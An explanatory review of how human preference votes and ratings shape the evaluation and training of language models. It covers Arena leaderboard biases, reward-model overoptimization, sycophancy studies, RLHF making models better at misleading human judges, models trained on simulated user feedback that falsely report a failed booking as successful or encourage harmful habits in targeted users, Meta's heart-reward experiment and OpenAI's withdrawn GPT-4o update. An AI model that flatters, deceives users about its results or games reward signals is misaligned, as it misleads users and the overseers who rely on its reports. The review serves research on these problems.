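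Arena's voters may still have unusual interests. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in the 2025 votes concerned programming or AI, and concluded that developers were overrepresented. Fradkin and colleagues classed only 13% of prompts as coding, but they used different categories, and their sample also included votes from 2024 and covered only English. Whether programming is overrepresented may depend on which assistant Arena is compared with, since software development accounted for about 40% of the Claude conversations in December 2025.

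The mix of prompts affects which model ranks first. Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately for each type of prompt. For processing and analysing data, the ranking correlated at only 0.60 with the overall ranking, and three Claude models were in the top five although none was in the overall top 20. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a company that wants a model for spreadsheets, even if every voter judged well.

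Some prompts reveal little about any model. More than 1,000 consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still chose a winner in 79% of these cases. In another 205, users asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a question they like to try on new models. Arena now limits how many votes it counts from the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

Arena inserts comparisons into ordinary chats, which partly tests for self-selection because it reaches people who came to use a model rather than compare two. The prompts in these chats were longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena expected scores to shift only slightly when it added these votes, although they were a minority of the total. Users could skip the vote, so this method doesn't measure the opinions of people who decline to vote.

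### What people say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 scores from 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first said how important various qualities were to them, such as being factual, helpful or safe. They then wrote prompts, read answers from up to four models and scored every answer from 1 to 100, instead of choosing when to vote.

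Length was again the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for the model and other features. Scores were 3.7 points higher for relevance to the prompt, 1.9 higher for lists or headings, and 2.1 lower for refusing or mentioning the limits of being an AI. Voluntary voting can't explain why these participants favoured longer answers. But half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, whereas Arena's answers average 800 tokens. Extra words probably add more useful content to a very short answer than to a long one.

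Participants' stated priorities at first seemed to have little to do with their ratings. Chen and colleagues chose one measurable feature of the text to stand for each quality. People who said a quality was especially important to them gave hardly any extra credit to answers with more of the matching feature (0.09 points on average, which could be due to chance).

However, the features were often poor substitutes. The researchers measured factual and informative content by counting numbers and capitalised words, but this count bore almost no relation to participants' own opinions of how factual an answer was. They then tried another measure, based on how other participants had judged each model. With this measure, people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong in it, by 0.93 points on average. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately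 matched each priority with the wrong quality.

People therefore seem to reward the qualities they say they value, as they perceive them, though their perceptions may be wrong. Participants considered longer answers more factual and informative, but Chen and colleagues did not independently check the facts. The longer answers may have contained more correct information or only seemed to. Someone who values accuracy could favor longer answers in either case.

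Participants' comments about a specific feature were more revealing than their general priorities. In these comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both shares are probably too low, because the program that searched the comments missed most indirect requests. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations.

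Personal information did little to help predict which answer someone would prefer. The best model that ignored who was rating picked the preferred answer in about 67% of pairs. Adding what participants had said or done in other conversations improved a simpler model of this kind by at most 0.13 percentage points. Fradkin and colleagues found much larger gains from knowing a user's tastes, but their users were simulated, with fixed tastes and up to 40 votes each. The PRISM data did show stable differences between people, especially in how much they liked long answers, but participants typically had only six conversations, too few to measure any one person's taste reliably.

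## What happens when models are trained or selected on ratings

A preference for long or agreeable answers could do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, where it only shifts some scores. In training, a developer rewards the answers people seem to approve of, generates new answers from the changed model, and rewards the best of those. This cycle often repeats thousands of times, so a small bias could grow with every round.

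Training on ratings can reward bad answers because the reward model may wrongly predict what people would approve of when answers no longer resemble those it was trained on. People may also approve of bad answers themselves. A more accurate reward model would make fewer prediction errors but would reproduce people's mistakes more closely.

### When training outruns the reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by three OpenAI researchers, measured how far a developer can optimize answers against a reward model. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because enough human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then selected answers that scored well with a smaller model, or trained a language model to produce them, and checked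 how the gold model scored those answers.

The smaller model's scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, the gain in gold score followed this formula:

G = d(α - βd), where d = √(ln n - (n - 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the original model would usually write, α is the initial benefit of selecting, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. G peaks when d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, keeping the best of 16 answers raises the gold score by 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.16 with 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data improved gold scores.

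The decline in gold scores points to one of the more harmful types of Goodhart's law, since the mildest type would only have slowed their rise. However, the decline is only in a simulated rater's scores. A developer could detect the same problem by asking people to rate the finished model's answers, as long as they could recognise a bad one.

Some developers train directly on preference votes without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the decline still occurs, as judged by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments gave no explicit rule for the effect of collecting more preference data. Developers therefore can't use them to calculate how many votes would make a given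 amount of training safe.

### How much preference votes reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether people's preferences could explain sycophancy. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

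This modest bias grew in some cases but not others. During reinforcement learning for Claude 2, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to whether users liked a text, and it repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

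The reward model did worst on misconceptions that were hard to recognise. The researchers told a model to agree with users' false beliefs, generated 4,096 answers to each one and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers failed to correct the user. A perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have left about 25% uncorrected, so the reward model often scored an untruthful answer above a truthful one.

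Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for this when analysing three sets of votes, including Arena's. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Earlier studies may therefore have counted some preference for correct answers as a preference for flattery. Pressure towards false agreement seems to be concentrated in certain topics and types of user, which makes it harder to detect in an average.

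### Approval that rises without correctness

Developers who rely on people to check a finished model have a bigger problem if training also makes its errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect, using two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

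The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write and run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to look for errors. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed people's judgments considerably:

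| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | All answers that people misjudged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: predicted Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Passages: predicted verdicts of evaluators with no time limit | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

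People judged the second model's answers less accurately than chance after it was trained. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test that a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

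The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so nobody could check an argument thoroughly in three minutes. The models were also small and are now old. The programming reward came from an automatic test rather than a human rating, although Wen and colleagues designed the test to resemble the few simple checks that students had made in a pilot study. Even so, a developer who compared these models by human approval would have concluded that training had improved them.

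### Training on users' own reactions

A model knows little about paid evaluators, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model could exploit what users reveal. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models simulating users.

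In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users, who couldn't see the failure, tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

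The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. But it does show that such users can affect a model's behaviour even when they are uncommon.

Meta has trained models on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

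The team then trained three models. Each had the same weights for helpfulness and safety (0.7 and 0.3) but a different weight for predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the models and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
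| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

The models said goodbye more often because users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. A goodbye often accompanies a satisfying conversation but doesn't make it satisfying, so this is a clear case of the causal type of Goodhart's law. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sounded more cheerful, but their replies didn't get longer.

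Before anyone trained on it, the same reward model predicted users' hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. Hearts and helpfulness also tended to rise together. Han and colleagues therefore had good reasons to consider hearts a useful signal, and the side effects appeared only when they trained for hearts.

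The fall in helpfulness may not be a loss of quality, however, because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which predicts the votes of paid annotators. The result shows that making the answers please users in one way made them less appealing to annotators. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a cheerful tone may be part of what people want.

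### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after such a problem got past its release tests. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

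The update did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company launched the update despite its testers' impressions because the users' ratings were positive.

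The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks thumbs data probably contributed, since users can favour agreeable answers, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. But OpenAI's account includes no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that reward caused. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful.

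The case is stronger evidence about testing than about training. Whatever made the model sycophantic, thumbs ratings and side-by-side votes from real users did not reveal the problem before launch, while a few experts felt a vague unease that proved justified. User feedback was still of some use after launch, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend before deciding to withdraw the update.

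Many users remained attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, the company made the older model available again to paying customers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying the company had underestimated how much people valued aspects of GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

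The protesters weren't asking for the April update, which had long been unavailable. According to OpenAI (2026), some needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Those are reasonable grounds for liking a model, but the protest doesn't show whether GPT-4o gave users better advice.

It also doesn't show what most users wanted. By the time OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That figure understates its appeal, since OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users. In later models, OpenAI let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. This setting can give people a friendlier tone if they want one without imposing it on everyone, as long as it doesn't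 also make the model more likely to agree with users.

### Tuning and choosing models for Arena

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an experimental chat version of its Maverick model (quoted in Willison 2025). The version people could download was different. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the high-scoring version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025).

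The site published more than 2,000 of the votes. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoticons. The ordinary version ranked 32nd when the site added it, according to a user's post that Techedt reproduces in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The gap suggests that tuning for conversation won many votes. These reports don't compare the two versions' accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the tuned answers were less accurate.

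A developer can also gain votes without special training, by testing many versions privately and publishing the winner. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before the Llama 4 launch. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" shows the effect of luck with two identical copies of a Cohere model submitted to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal ability. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer allowed to publish only the better score would still have gained 17 points from chance.

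The two sides also disagree about how large this advantage usually is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins fewer than 52%.

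The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If a developer submitted 27 copies with margins like these, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. More votes would shrink this error, and new votes after release would gradually remove it. Arena therefore promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

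New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from tastes most voters share, such as a liking for long answers. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that helping models optimise for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". But this advantage could mislead buyers who read the leaderboard as a ranking of general ability.

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on three mixtures of data. As the share of data from Arena rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena prompts. Its score on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena points out that an AI model, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a model with Arena-like prompts, but some of the improvement could come from real skill at answering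 open questions, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure.

### Remedies

The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from Wen and colleagues, who changed the training reward to depend on whether the answer was correct. The models then answered correctly more often, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The same training method worked well with the new reward, so the fault lay in the original reward.

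When a reward is based on automatic tests, those tests need to be thorough. The reward in the main programming experiment was also automatic, but it used only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write programs that passed easy tests and failed harder ones. Many requests, such as those for personal advice, can't be tested automatically.

More careful raters may help where answers can't be checked automatically, but they aren't a complete solution. In one of the passage experiments, the reward model was trained on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit, and training still led people to approve more wrong answers. The reward model may have matched those judgments poorly, or the evaluators may have made errors of their own. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found an easier improvement, which was to add an explicit request for truthful answers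 before each conversation the reward model scored. The answers it scored highest were then less sycophantic.

Asking for ratings later helps only if the delay is long enough for users to see the result. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users rated the assistant after acting on its advice about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They enjoyed the experience at first, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but real habits can also be pleasant long before they do harm.

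Long-term results are also harder to train on, because many things besides the answer affect them. Meta's team warns that whether a user stays with the chatbot, for example, can be much harder to predict than hearts. Staying is also an indirect measure, since people can keep using a product that isn't good for them. None of these experiments compared training on immediate ratings with training on delayed ones, so the argument for delay is mostly that people can observe more of an answer's results before they rate it.

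A developer can keep users' reactions as one reward among several and limit their weight. At Meta, the lower weight on hearts produced about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness that the higher weight did. The team also suggests rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which should stop the pointless goodbyes, but it hasn't tested this.

Williams and colleagues tried using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. Mixing in standard safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

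After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It published these plans a week after the April update launched, too early to report results. Such tests could plausibly have caught that update, which flattered users in general.

Standard tests may not catch a model that flatters only a few users. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the test scores without removing the harmful behaviour. An AI judge did better on conversations like those used in training, where it could detect open encouragement of drug use or violence. It was much less reliable at detecting when an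 assistant steered users away from a booking it had failed to make.
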